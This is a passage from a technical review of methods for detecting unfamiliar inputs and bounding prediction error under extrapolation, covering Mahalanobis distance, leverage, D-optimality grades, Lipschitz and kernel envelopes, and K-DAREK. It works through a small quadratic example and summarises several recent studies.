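In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) show that Mahalanobis distance can detect unfamiliar inputs but can also miss them. They trained models on 11 chemical measurements of white wines, then checked whether various scores were higher for red wines than for unseen whites. A randomly chosen red had a larger Mahalanobis distance than a randomly chosen white 98 percent of the time. When they kept only reds and whites with matching distances, this fell to 54 percent,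 where 50 is chance, although a classifier trained on the colour labels could still reach 95. The matched reds had unusual combinations of features, such as low sulfur dioxide with high acidity, without being far from the centre. They were also harder to predict. The outputs were synthetic, so the true uncertainty was known, and its variance was 1.36 times as high for the matched reds as for the matched whites. The test covered only one shift, with about 134 wines of each colour.

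### Leverage

Leverage applies to linear models, which multiply each feature by a parameter and add up the results. Let φ(x) be the list of features at x, and let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the training inputs. The leverage is

h(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x).

If the observations contain independent noise of variance σ², the variance of the fitted prediction at x is σ² times the leverage h(x). For a straight line, which has the features 1 and x, the leverage on the running dataset is h(x) = 1/3 + (x − 1)²/2. It is at most 0.83 on the data, 2.33 at x = 3 and about 41 at x = 10. For any linear model with a constant term and n training points, leverage equals 1/n plus the squared Mahalanobis distance of the features divided by n − 1, so it has the same weaknesses as that distance. In the wine test, a leverage-type score from Bayesian linear regression separated the wines almost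 perfectly before the matching and did no better than chance afterwards.

The leverage formula does not use the outputs. If the true function had been y = 2x, the three observations would have been 0, 2 and 4 and the fitted line would have been exactly right everywhere, but the leverage at x = 3 would still have been 2.33. Leverage therefore cannot show whether the model has the wrong form.

Leverage can even be lower for the model with the larger error. A parabola has the features 1, x and x², and its leverage at x = 3 is 19, about eight times the line's. Yet the parabola correctly predicts 9, while the line misses by 3.33. The parabola's higher leverage means that noise in the training data would affect its prediction more, but these data have no noise, and all of the line's error comes from misspecification.

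### The D-optimality grade

A related measure compares a new input with a few extreme training inputs, called the active set. An algorithm chooses as many training inputs as the model has parameters, maximizing the determinant of their feature matrix. This determinant is the volume that their feature vectors span. The features of any new input are a weighted sum of the features in the active set, and the extrapolation grade γ is the largest absolute value among these weights.

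For the straight line, the active set is x = 0 and x = 2. The features at x = 3 are −0.5 times those at 0 plus 1.5 times those at 2, so the grade γ is 1.5. Replacing an active input with a new one multiplies the determinant by the size of the replaced input's weight, so a grade above 1 means the new input would enlarge the volume. *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and colleagues, 2022) uses 1 as the threshold for extrapolation in interatomic potentials. The grade does not depend on the units of the features.

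But a few extreme inputs can hide a large gap in the training data. Suppose the running dataset also had points at x = 100, 101 and 102. The active set for the line would then be 0 and 102, and x = 50 would get a grade of 0.51, although the nearest training point is 48 units away. Leverage and the Mahalanobis distance would also be close to their minimum there.

### D-optimality against ensembles for interatomic potentials

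In *Model accuracy and data heterogeneity shape uncertainty quantification*, Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the grade on potentials for tungsten. Their models are linear in their parameters and describe each atom's surroundings with 15 to 945 numbers. They compared the grade with an ensemble of six such models, which flagged a case as unfamiliar when at least one member's prediction deviated from the ensemble average by more than a threshold set from the training errors.

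In the first experiment, the training data were stretched crystals, simulation snapshots and simple defects, as is typical in practice, and the test data contained more complex defects. In the second, the training set was a deliberate mixture of 30 stretched crystals and 30 tiny tungsten spheres in a vacuum, and it included none of the kinds of configuration in the test set. The table gives the share that each method flagged with the largest models, using forces for the ensemble.

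| Training set | What the method judged | Ensemble | D-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Whole configurations | about 84% | over 99% |
| Typical | Single atoms | 55% | 64% |
| Mixed | Whole configurations | 0.076% | 75.4% |
| Mixed | Single atoms | 0.265% | 10% |

Shuang and colleagues conclude that D-optimality is the more conservative method, and it takes less computation because it needs only one model. But flagging more cases is weaker than bounding their error. A method that flagged everything would score 100 percent in every row, and γ is a dimensionless number that can't be converted into an error. With the typical training set, both methods passed some atoms whose forces were wrong by up to 1 electronvolt per ångström and flagged others that were off by only 0.05.

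With the mixed training set, both methods underpredicted the errors. The ensemble's threshold had to cover the spheres, whose surface atoms are hard to predict, so it was far too high for everything else. D-optimality failed as it did in the example of the line with extra points near 100. The extreme surface atoms dominated the active set, so new defects inside the crystal looked ordinary by comparison. Grades had reached about a million with the typical training set, but ranged only from about 0.1 to 10 with the mixed one.

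The proposed remedy divides the training data into groups of similar structures, computes a grade against each group, and keeps the smallest. In the example with two groups of points, this raises the grade at x = 50 from 0.51 to 25. On a simulated fractured crystal, the grouped version flagged many more atoms on the fracture surface, and these atoms had larger errors. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) applies a similar idea to large pretrained potentials, with a separate centre and covariance for each cluster of learned features.

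### Distance in a network's learned features

For images and similar data, the distance between raw inputs is a poor measure of how much their content differs. Shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixels but not what it shows. A common solution is to measure distance between the network's features, the numbers its last hidden layer computes from the input.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that such distances detect unfamiliar images much better in some networks than in others. When the threshold admitted 95 percent of familiar images, 58 percent of unfamiliar ones also passed in one network, compared with 31 percent in another that was a slightly less accurate classifier. In the first network, feature vectors varied in length far more than the Mahalanobis formula assumes, and images with short vectors received small distances whatever they showed. Single-colour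 images often have short vectors, so they could pass as familiar. Rescaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

Rescaling can't help if the network maps two different inputs to the same features. Suppose a network for the running dataset computes the feature min(x, 2), which equals x up to 2 and stays at 2 beyond that. On the training data this feature is identical to x, so the network fits exactly as well as the straight line. But x = 3 and x = 10 now have the same feature as the training point x = 2. Their distance from the data is therefore zero, their leverage is 0.83, and the prediction for both is 3.67, which is wrong by 5.33 at x = 3 and by 96.33 at x = 10.

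Feature collapse occurs because training rewards a network for keeping the differences between inputs that help with its task, and nothing stops it from dropping the rest. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) show in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* that one popular training objective actively encourages collapse. Two models trained with that objective classified small photographs with about 94 percent accuracy. They were also tested on whether they assigned higher uncertainty to images of house numbers than to those photographs. Given one random image of each kind, one model performed at chance level and the other ranked the pair correctly 88 percent of the time. Both models reached 96 percent on this test when they used a network designed to preserve distances, although that network also had a different architecture.

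### Spectral normalisation and its limits

The distance-preserving design combines two parts. Each block of the network adds a correction g(x) to its input, so its output is x + g(x). Spectral normalisation then limits how much g can stretch distances, by dividing each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor and multiplying by a chosen constant. If g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1, it cannot cancel the difference between them. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the resulting guarantee for a whole network h. With n blocks,

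(1 − α)ⁿ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit rules out complete collapse, but it weakens quickly with depth. With ten blocks and α = 0.9, the network may still shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion.

The guarantee often doesn't apply. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no network with fewer outputs than inputs can satisfy such a lower limit, and image networks nearly always reduce the number of dimensions. Practitioners also tend to set the constant between 3 and 6 because this works better, while the theory needs it below 1. Smith and colleagues partly explain why the method helps anyway. Under certain conditions, coarse differences between images survive even though fine detail does not. They found few violations on ordinary images, but when they searched for violations, they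 found pairs of very different images with nearly the same features. This matters most when an optimiser chooses the inputs, since it may find such images too.

Even if a model preserved distances perfectly, the distances between its features would only reproduce those between its inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable input distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data, which is why learned features were used.

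Wizgall and colleagues ran a controlled test on tables of numerical data, comparing spectral normalisation with strong weight decay, a standard way of keeping parameters small. Spectral normalisation preserved local distances better in all eight methods they tried, while weight decay had no effect on those distances. With spectral normalisation, uncertainty estimates improved for the four methods that calculate uncertainty from a single network's features. They did not improve for ensembles or dropout, and they got worse for one other method. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the test does not show how much of the gain would remain far from the training data.

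### Checking that error rises with distance

Every distance measure can fail, so the modeller has to test the candidates on the problem at hand. Some published checks, including a score in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025), test only whether a model's stated uncertainty rises with distance. For a bound, the modeller also needs to check whether the actual error rises with distance.

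1. Withhold whole groups of data, such as one type of defect or the outermost fifth of the inputs. Randomly chosen examples would be too similar to the rest.
2. Refit the model without them, including any network that supplies the features. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) recommends withholding data in this way to detect feature collapse.
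3. Compare error with distance on the withheld inputs, and prefer the measure that orders the errors best. Look especially for large errors at small distances, because these are the cases that break a bound.
4. Repeat with other groups, since a measure that works for one kind of novelty may miss another.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take this further in *Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems*. They reserve test points beyond the sampled range, fit a second model to the errors there, and use it to predict the error farther out. They report that this worked for a simulated power cycle, but the second model is also extrapolating.

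On the running dataset, the check takes three refits. When x = 1 is withheld, the line through the other two points misses its value by 1. When one of the end points is withheld, the line misses by 2. The withheld point is 1 unit from the nearest remaining point in every case, so that distance does not distinguish the cases. Leverage, computed from the two remaining points, does, since it is 0.5 for the middle point and 5 for the end points, where the error is larger. But leverage does not reliably indicate the size of the error. At x = 3, the line fitted to all three points misses by 3.33, more than at the withheld end points, although the leverage there is only 2.33.

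## Building a worst-case envelope from a limit on how fast the truth can change

A Lipschitz constant, L, limits how much the true output can change per unit of distance between inputs, so it can be used to convert distance from the training data into an error bound. The bound assumes that the true function f satisfies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs in a stated region.

### The envelope

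Suppose we have exact observations y₁, …, yₙ at the inputs x₁, …, xₙ. For each observation, the assumption gives

yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ f(x) ≤ yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖.

All n statements hold at once, so the truth lies between the largest of the lower limits and the smallest of the upper limits:

maxᵢ (yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖) ≤ f(x) ≤ minᵢ (yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖).

These two functions of x are the edges of the worst-case envelope. If each observation may be off by up to ε, every lower limit drops by ε and every upper limit rises by ε.

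In the running dataset the truth is y = x², whose slope is 2x, so the true constant between 0 and 3 is 6. At x = 3 the three observations give upper limits of 18, 13 and 10 and lower limits of −18, −11 and −2. The envelope therefore runs from −2 to 10 and contains the true value, 9.

The nearest observation sets both edges here, as it always does beyond the end of one-dimensional data. In a gap, observations on both sides contribute. At x = 1.5, the point at x = 1 sets the upper edge at 4, and the point at x = 2 sets the lower edge at 1.

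We built the envelope without using a model. The error of any prediction g(x) is at most the larger of its distances to the envelope's two edges. The least-squares line predicts 5.67 at x = 3, so its error there is at most 7.67. The midpoint of the envelope, 4, has the smallest bound of any prediction, 6. But a prediction with a smaller bound can still have a larger error. Here the midpoint's actual error is 5 and the line's is 3.33.

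### Why no narrower envelope follows

The upper edge itself satisfies the assumption. Each upper limit changes by at most L per unit of distance, so their pointwise minimum does too. The edge also passes through every observation. At xⱼ, the limit from observation j is yⱼ, and no other limit is lower because the assumption requires yⱼ ≤ yᵢ + L‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖.

So the truth could be the upper edge or, by the same argument, the lower edge. Any weighted average of the two edges also fits the data and changes no faster than L, so every value from −2 to 10 is possible at x = 3. A narrower envelope would exclude a function consistent with our assumptions and data.

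The envelope widens quickly when there are many features. Moving 1 unit in each of 100 features covers a distance of 10, so the envelope around a single observation is 20L wide at that point. Setting a separate limit for each direction, similar to the slope-weighted distance of Savvides and colleagues, helps if the function is flat in most directions.

Chang, Gillette and Maulik (2024), in *Leveraging Interpolation Models and Error Bounds for Verifiable Scientific Machine Learning*, use the same idea to extend an interpolation error bound beyond the convex hull of the data. They predict the value at the hull point nearest the new input, then add L times the distance between the two points to the error bound. On the running dataset, this gives a prediction of 4 at x = 3 with an error of at most L. They consider this reasonable for short distances but warn that errors can be extremely large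 far from the hull.

### Reading the constant off the data

The steepest slope between any two observations is 3, from x = 1 to x = 2. The table compares this choice of L with some others.

| L | Source of the number | Envelope at x = 1.5 | At x = 3 | At x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Steepest slope between observations | 2.5 only | 1 to 7 | −20 to 28 |
| 4 | True limit between 0 and 2 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 8 | −28 to 36 |
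| 6 | True limit between 0 and 3 | 1 to 4 | −2 to 10 | −44 to 52 |
| 9 | Three times the steepest observed slope | −0.5 to 5.5 | −5 to 13 | −68 to 76 |
| 20 | True limit between 0 and 10 | −6 to 11 | −16 to 24 | −156 to 164 |
| | *True value* | *2.25* | *9* | *100* |

With L = 3 the envelope misses the truth at x = 3. It also misses at x = 1.5, in the middle of the data, where it shrinks to the single value 2.5. The steepest observed slope is the smallest constant that the data permit, and it allows only a straight line between the two points that produced it, so a truth that curves between them breaks the limit.

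More data from the same interval would raise the estimate to at most 4, and the envelope at x = 3 would still miss the true value. The envelope needs a constant that holds between the data and the new input, and observations from elsewhere don't determine it. For y = x², the constant grows as the region extends, so an L that is correct up to x = 3 is too small at x = 10.

### Ways to set the constant

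The safest source for the limit is a physical law that also holds outside the data. If a vehicle can't exceed 30 metres per second, its position has a Lipschitz constant of 30 with respect to time, whether or not anyone has recorded it at full speed. When the equations are known except for a disturbance of limited size, differentiating them can give the constant. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* does this for a simulated car whose acceleration has an unknown error. The unknown part of the car's next velocity has a Lipschitz constant, with respect to its current velocity, equal to the size of the acceleration error times the length of a time step, or 0.005 for a 5 percent error and a 0.1-second step.

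Without such a law, a modeller can multiply the steepest observed slope by a safety factor. One way to choose the factor is to withhold the outermost data and find the smallest factor that would have covered them. If we withhold x = 2, the steepest remaining slope is 1, but reaching the true value of 4 from the point at x = 1 takes a slope of 3, so the factor would have had to be 3. Applied to the full dataset, this factor gives L = 9 and an envelope from −5 to 13 at x = 3, which contains the truth. The same factor fails at x = 10, because a test one unit beyond the data is only weak evidence that the factor will hold eight units beyond.

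An extreme-value estimate treats the observed slopes as a random sample and uses them to estimate how large the steepest slope could be. The modeller draws many batches of input pairs, keeps the steepest slope from each batch, and fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. The estimated upper end serves as L. This corrects for the chance that the sample missed the steepest pair, but only within the region sampled. For y = x², the slope between a and b is a + b, so pairs drawn from 0 to 2 have slopes below 4, and adding more pairs only brings the estimate closer to 4. The method also needs more than three observations, and noise can ruin the estimate. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and each output is off by up to 0.1, noise alone can produce a slope of 20.

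Using estimated constants often makes a bound tighter and more useful on average, but it removes the guarantee. Chang and colleagues replaced the worst-case quantities in their interpolation bound with estimates from nearby data points. They found that the new version predicted the true error better, but they state that the true error can exceed it.

### Limiting a norm instead of a slope

Kernel methods replace the limit on slope with a limit on a more general measure of a function's size and roughness. A kernel k(x, x′) is a formula for how similar two inputs are. One common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they separate. Weighted sums of kernels, f(x) = Σ aⱼk(x, zⱼ), form a space of functions, and the norm of such a function comes from

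‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Functions that take large values or vary rapidly have large norms. We assume that the true function belongs to this space and has norm at most Γ.

For exact observations, the bound takes three steps.

1. Find the function s with the smallest norm that passes through all the data. It is s(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, K holds the similarities among the training inputs, and y lists the outputs.
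2. Compute the power function, P(x) = √(k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)). It is zero at every training input and grows away from them.
3. Multiply by the norm limit: |f(x) − s(x)| ≤ Γ·P(x).

The bound holds because f − s is zero at every training input, which in this space makes it perpendicular to the kernels centred there. Its value at x therefore depends only on the part of the kernel centred at x that no combination of those kernels can reproduce. The length of that part is P(x), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |f(x) − s(x)| is at most ‖f − s‖ times P(x). Because s and f − s are also perpendicular, ‖f − s‖² equals ‖f‖² − ‖s‖², and we can replace Γ with the smaller √(Γ² − ‖s‖²).

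With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), the smallest-norm function through the running dataset has norm 4.03 and predicts 1.54 at x = 3. The power function is 0.59 at x = 2.5, 0.92 at x = 3 and almost exactly 1 at x = 4. If Γ is 10, the sharper version of the bound gives an envelope from −6.88 to 9.96 at x = 3, which just contains the true value.

Unlike the Lipschitz envelope, this one stops widening farther out, because the power function levels off at 1. At x = 4 it runs from −9.07 to 9.23, but the true value is 16. Under this kernel, a function with a norm of at most 10 can't exceed 10 anywhere, so anyone who sets Γ = 10 also caps the output at 10, perhaps without meaning to.

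### The narrowest kernel bound under bounded noise

Noisy observations complicate the bound, because the truth no longer has to pass through them. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives the narrowest possible bound when the noise has a known limit. The limit can apply to each measurement, to the total squared noise, or to combinations of measurements. For simplicity, suppose each noise value wⱼ is at most ε in size.

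The highest possible truth at x is then the largest f(x) among all functions that have a norm of at most Γ and pass within ε of every measurement. This problem has one constraint for the norm and one for each measurement. Lahr and colleagues merge them into a single constraint by giving each measurement a weight, 1/σⱼ²:

‖f‖² + Σ wⱼ²/σⱼ² ≤ Γ² + Σ ε²/σⱼ².

A function that meets all the separate constraints also meets the merged one. Maximising f(x) under the merged constraint may therefore give too high a limit but never too low a one. The maximum has an explicit formula,

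f(x) ≤ μ(x) + β√V(x), with β² = Γ² + Σ ε²/σⱼ² − yᵀ(K + D)⁻¹y,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the σⱼ². Here μ(x) and V(x) are the mean and variance from Gaussian process regression, a standard method that treats the unknown function as random, with the kernel as its covariance. The square root of V(x) plays the part of the power function.

In ordinary Gaussian process regression, σⱼ² is the variance of the noise. Here the σⱼ can be chosen freely, and every choice gives a valid bound. Lahr and colleagues prove that the best choice gives exactly the narrowest bound and that any local minimum of the search is global. Several earlier formulas are the same bound with the σⱼ fixed in advance, which is why they were wider than necessary. The usual probabilistic bounds for Gaussian processes have a similar form, but they need assumptions about the noise distribution that rule out biased or adversarial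 errors.

In a test, they estimated a simulated drone's acceleration at different tilt angles from measurements disturbed by wind, which could be stronger horizontally than vertically. They measured how far each method's bound exceeded the optimum, relative to the uncertainty before any data. With 100 measurements, the average excess was 0.70 for an earlier explicit formula, 0.22 for the best bound that ignores the wind's direction, and below 0.01 for the new method. With 1,000 measurements, an exact solver took about five minutes. The new method, stopped early, took five seconds and had an average excess of 0.15. Its bound was still valid because every setting of the σⱼ gives a valid bound. More than 95 percent of the best σⱼ tended to infinity, which removes those measurements from the calculation. Similarly, only one or two observations determine the Lipschitz envelope at any given input.

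Under this assumption, noise matters little for the running dataset. If each observation could be off by 0.1, the envelope at x = 3 would widen from [−6.88, 9.96] to about [−6.99, 9.97], so nearly all its width comes from Γ.

### How a wrong norm limit fails

The drone test doesn't show what happens when Γ is wrong, because the true function's norm exactly equalled the assumed limit. In the running dataset, a Γ below 4.03 makes the number under the square root negative, so the data refute the assumption. At 4.03, the envelope at x = 3 is the single value 1.54. Between 4.03 and 9.05, the formula returns an ordinary-looking envelope that does not contain 9, and nothing in the data reveals the error. Doubling the smallest permitted norm as a safety factor gives an upper edge of 7.97, still below 9.

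Γ is also harder to set than L. An engineer can often say how much a temperature could change per metre, but a norm depends on the kernel and rarely has a physical meaning. For the kernel bound they examine, Chang and colleagues know of no way to estimate the norm assuming only a Lipschitz constant.

If the kernel is wrong for the true function, there can be no valid choice of Γ. Under the kernel used here, no polynomial other than zero has a finite norm on any interval, so y = x² violates the assumption for every Γ. The envelope with Γ = 10 contains the truth at x = 3 only because some other function in the space takes the same values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

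### Keeping derivatives within the range seen in the data

Pfister and Bühlmann deliberately take their constants from the data and state the assumption that justifies this. For a chosen order q, they assume that, in every direction, the q-th derivative of the true function outside the data stays between the lowest and highest values it takes inside. For q = 1, this means the function never rises or falls more steeply outside the data than it does inside.

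The bound comes from Taylor's theorem, which writes a function's value at a new input in terms of its value and derivatives at a starting point, plus a remainder. The remainder contains the q-th derivative at some unknown point between the two. Pfister and Bühlmann replace that derivative with its highest observed value to get an upper limit and its lowest to get a lower limit. They repeat this from every starting point in the data region and keep the tightest limits. Like the Lipschitz envelope, the result can't be made narrower, because functions that satisfy the assumption come arbitrarily close to both edges.

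Suppose we know y = x² everywhere from 0 to 2. Its slope there ranges from 0 to 4. Extrapolating from y = 4 at x = 2 gives first-order limits of 4 + 0 = 4 and 4 + 4 = 8 at x = 3. This interval is half as wide as the Lipschitz envelope with L = 4, because it also uses the fact that the function never decreases. But it misses the true value, 9, because the slope keeps rising after x = 2.

The second-order version does much better. The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so both limits at x = 3 are 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the bound has no width. But the second-order bound fails for y = x³, known on the same interval. The second derivative ranges from 0 to 12 there, so the limits at x = 3 are 20 and 26, while the true value is 27. The data don't determine which order to trust. A higher order also requires estimates of higher derivatives, which are difficult to get from noisy observations. With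 several features, Pfister and Bühlmann's software handles only the first order.

Unlike plain distance, the bound accounts for directions in which the function barely changes, and it stays narrow there. Pfister and Bühlmann ran simulations in which a quarter of each feature's range was missing and half of the new inputs lay outside the data. They sorted the new inputs by the width of the bound and, separately, by distance to the nearest training point. The error stayed low for about 75 percent of the inputs when sorted by width and about 50 percent when sorted by distance, because some of the inputs outside the data were still predictable.

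Pfister and Bühlmann also tested 80 percent prediction intervals on two real datasets, predicting the mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown and the age of abalone, a shellfish, from body measurements. They divided each dataset into eight groups by crown area or shell length and withheld one group at a time. Standard intervals and those adjusted by conformal prediction covered too few of the true values in some groups. Intervals widened by the derivative bounds avoided this but were somewhat too wide. Only the two end groups test prediction beyond the observed range, because the other six lie between groups. Pfister and Bühlmann find the results encouraging but say their assumption cannot be checked.

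### Carrying the bound through a neural network

A neural network computes its output in stages, and later stages can magnify the errors of earlier ones. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* introduces K-DAREK, a method that uses a network designed to limit this magnification.

Suppose the truth is h₂(h₁(x)) and the network has learned an approximation of each stage. The learned first stage is off by at most u₁, and the learned second stage is off by at most u₂ when both versions receive the same input. If h₂ has Lipschitz constant L₂, an input error of u₁ changes its output by at most L₂u₁. The total error is therefore at most

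u₂ + L₂u₁.

With u₁ = 0.1, L₂ = 3 and u₂ = 0.2, the bound is 3 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5. In a deeper network the step repeats, and each stage multiplies the accumulated error by its own constant. An earlier method, DAREK, works this way. K-DAREK has only two blocks, so it needs the step only once.

The first block passes each input feature through its own small network, and spectral normalisation sets a limit on how much these networks can stretch distances. The block's error bound is a constant times the distance from each feature to the nearest stored training value, summed over the features. The second block consists of splines, curves made of cubic pieces that meet at points called knots. The knots come from training examples, so the model's error there is known. Between knots, the bound interpolates these known errors and adds a term that depends on an assumed limit on the true function's higher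 derivatives.

This construction assumes that the truth has a Lipschitz constant L and that it splits into two blocks, each staying within its share of that constant. K-DAREK simply assigns each block the square root of L. Measuring distance one feature at a time can also miss how far an input is from the stored examples. If those examples are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the new input (0, 1) matches a stored value in each feature, so the first block's error term is zero although both examples are 1 unit away. Only the spline term can then widen the bound. The method could therefore also miss unusual combinations of features, like those of the red wines that Mahalanobis distance missed.

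### Violation rates and the width behind them

The table shows how often the truth fell outside each method's bound. For the ensembles and Gaussian processes, the bound is three standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

| Test | K-DAREK | Ensemble | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cos x, 50 training points | 0.27% | 4.3% | 0% |
| cos x, 1,000 training points | 0% | 2.8% | 36% |
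| Six real datasets, two features | 0% | 28–45% | 0.05–0.9% |
| Six real datasets, all numerical features | 0–0.75% | 4–21% | 0.05–1.7% |

K-DAREK had clearly fewer violations than the ensembles. The difference between K-DAREK and Gaussian processes was small except in the test with 1,000 points, where the Gaussian process was very accurate but its bound averaged only 0.02. DAREK had a violation rate of 8.5 percent on the first test.

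K-DAREK's low violation rates came with wide bounds. On cos x, its average bound was 2.07. Since cos x never exceeds 1 in absolute value, predicting zero everywhere with a bound of 1 would also have had no violations. On 10 cos x, with a slightly larger set of knots, the average bound was 10.1, again more than the function's maximum of 10. Without spectral normalisation, the bound was far wider, averaging 2,379, with almost no change in accuracy. Width is not reported for the real datasets, so the zero violation rates there are hard to judge.

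Most of these tests used new inputs from the same range as the training data, but one experiment excluded all training data between −3 and 3. Its five functions each added a smooth bump, 10 units high at x = 0, to a different background. K-DAREK had no violations in the gap. A Gaussian process had none on four of the functions, with average bounds 12 to 16 times narrower than K-DAREK's, and a violation rate of 7.5 percent on the fifth. Two neural networks with approximate Gaussian processes as their last layer, which use spectral normalisation to prevent feature collapse, had violation rates between 54 and 98 percent. Part of the bump extended beyond the gap into the training data. With a flat background, the slope at the edge of the gap is already 80 percent of the steepest slope inside it, so a constant estimated from the training data was nearly large enough. A narrow bump wholly inside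 the gap would be a harder test.

Another experiment measured the effect of too small a constant, using 10 cos x with some noise.

| Share of the estimated constant used | Average bound | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.98 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.32 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 0.52 | 44.5% |

The prediction error was practically the same in all three cases, so checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake. With half the constant, the bound was about a quarter as wide but still covered 93 percent of the test values, because the original bound had so much slack. That slack came from testing inside the training range, and a bound for inputs farther out might have less. In a separate test that predicted the position of faces in photographs, violations occurred where the constant estimated from the data was too small.

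### A control test

The bounds were also used in a simulation where a car had to reach a goal without hitting other cars whose behaviour was unknown. A planner proposed a route, and a safety filter chose the control input closest to that route that would avoid a collision for any error within the bound. At the lowest level of acceleration noise, the collision rate was 1.8 percent with DAREK and 1.1 percent with K-DAREK.

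This improvement could easily be chance, because each rate comes from 450 runs and collisions fell only from about eight to five. The car got stuck in 3.5 percent of runs, up from 2.8 percent, and the success rate stayed at 95.3 percent. K-DAREK also had fewer collisions at the two higher noise levels, with rates of 0.6 and 0.4 percent against 1.1 percent for DAREK at both. The experiment did not include ensembles or Gaussian processes, so it does not show whether a worst-case bound makes the car safer than a probabilistic one.

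### What network verification bounds instead

Network verification is a separate field with similar vocabulary. Tools such as CROWN use a trained network's weights to prove that its output stays within certain limits for a given set of inputs, without reference to the true function.

For the least-squares line, a verifier could prove that every input between 2.9 and 3 gives an output between 5.47 and 5.67. The proof would be correct, but the true values for those inputs run from 8.41 to 9. Verification can show that a small change in the input won't cause a large change in the output, or that a controller will never issue a forbidden command, but conclusions about the true values also require an error bound. The Lipschitz envelope with L = 6 contains the true values over the same inputs, but it runs from −2 to 10, which is 60 times as wide as the verified range.

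## Bounding error when the form of the true function is partly known

A Lipschitz constant limits only how steep the true function can be. If we also know the function's formula, apart from a few parameters, the same observations give a much narrower bound. For the running dataset, the Lipschitz envelope with L = 6 runs from −2 to 10 at x = 3, while assuming a quadratic leaves only one possible value, 9. However, small errors in the data can become large errors in the prediction, and the bound can fail without warning if the formula is wrong.

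### How errors in the data grow

Exactly one quadratic passes through three observations y₀, y₁ and y₂ at x = 0, 1 and 2:

p(x) = y₀·(x − 1)(x − 2)/2 − y₁·x(x − 2) + y₂·x(x − 1)/2.

The factors that multiply the observations are the Lagrange weights. Each equals 1 at its own observation's input and 0 at the other two, so the formula reproduces the data. At x = 3 the weights are 1, −3 and 3, which gives

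p(3) = y₀ − 3y₁ + 3y₂ = 0 − 3 + 12 = 9.

If each observation may be off by up to e, the prediction at x = 3 can be off by as much as e + 3e + 3e = 7e. This happens when the middle observation is too low by e and the other two are too high by e. At x = 10 the weights are 36, −80 and 45, so the error can reach 161e. Between the observations it never exceeds 1.25e. With e = 0.1, the bound at x = 3 runs from 8.3 to 9.7, which is still far narrower than the Lipschitz envelope.

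A weaker assumption makes the prediction more sensitive to errors in the observations. If the true function may be a cubic, we need four observations to determine it instead of three. If we add one at x = 1.5, the prediction at x = 3 weights the observations at 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 by −1, 9, −16 and 9, so its error can reach 35e instead of 7e.

The fourth observation could instead be used to test whether the true function is quadratic, but the test is weak. The prediction at x = 1.5 from the other three observations is uncertain by 1.25e, and the new observation is uncertain by e, so a quadratic is consistent with any mismatch up to 2.25e, or 0.225 when e = 0.1. Suppose the true function is x² + 0.6·x(x − 1)(x − 2) and the observations happen to be exact. The mismatch is then 0.225, so the quadratic passes the test, but the true value at x = 3 is 12.6, well outside the bound of 8.3 to 9.7.

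### Why flexible models extrapolate unstably

The same calculation works for polynomials of any degree. Suppose the truth and the fitted model are both polynomials of degree at most n, and they differ by at most e everywhere between −1 and 1. Then at any input x above 1, they differ by at most e·Tₙ(x), where Tₙ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n. These polynomials are defined by T₀(x) = 1, T₁(x) = x and Tₙ₊₁(x) = 2x·Tₙ(x) − Tₙ₋₁(x). For inputs between −1 and 1, Tₙ oscillates between −1 and 1, reaching those values n + 1 times, and beyond that interval it grows steeply.

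No polynomial of degree n can do worse. If some q of degree n stayed between −1 and 1 on the interval but exceeded Tₙ at a point outside it, we could scale q down until the two were equal at that point. The scaled q would lie strictly between −1 and 1 on the interval, so Tₙ − q would change sign between each peak of Tₙ and the neighbouring trough. Tₙ − q would then have n zeros in the interval and another at the point outside, but a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n can have at most n zeros.

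The running dataset covers 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, so we subtract 1 from x before using Tₙ. At x = 3 the factor for a quadratic is T₂(2) = 7, the same as before. The three observations happen to lie where the shifted T₂ reaches −1 or 1, its extremes on this range, so even knowing the truth to within e at every input from 0 to 2 would not reduce the worst-case error. The table shows the largest possible error as a multiple of e.

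| Degree | x = 2.1 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 7 | 161 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 362 | 930,249 |
| 10 | 42 | 262,087 | 1.7 trillion |

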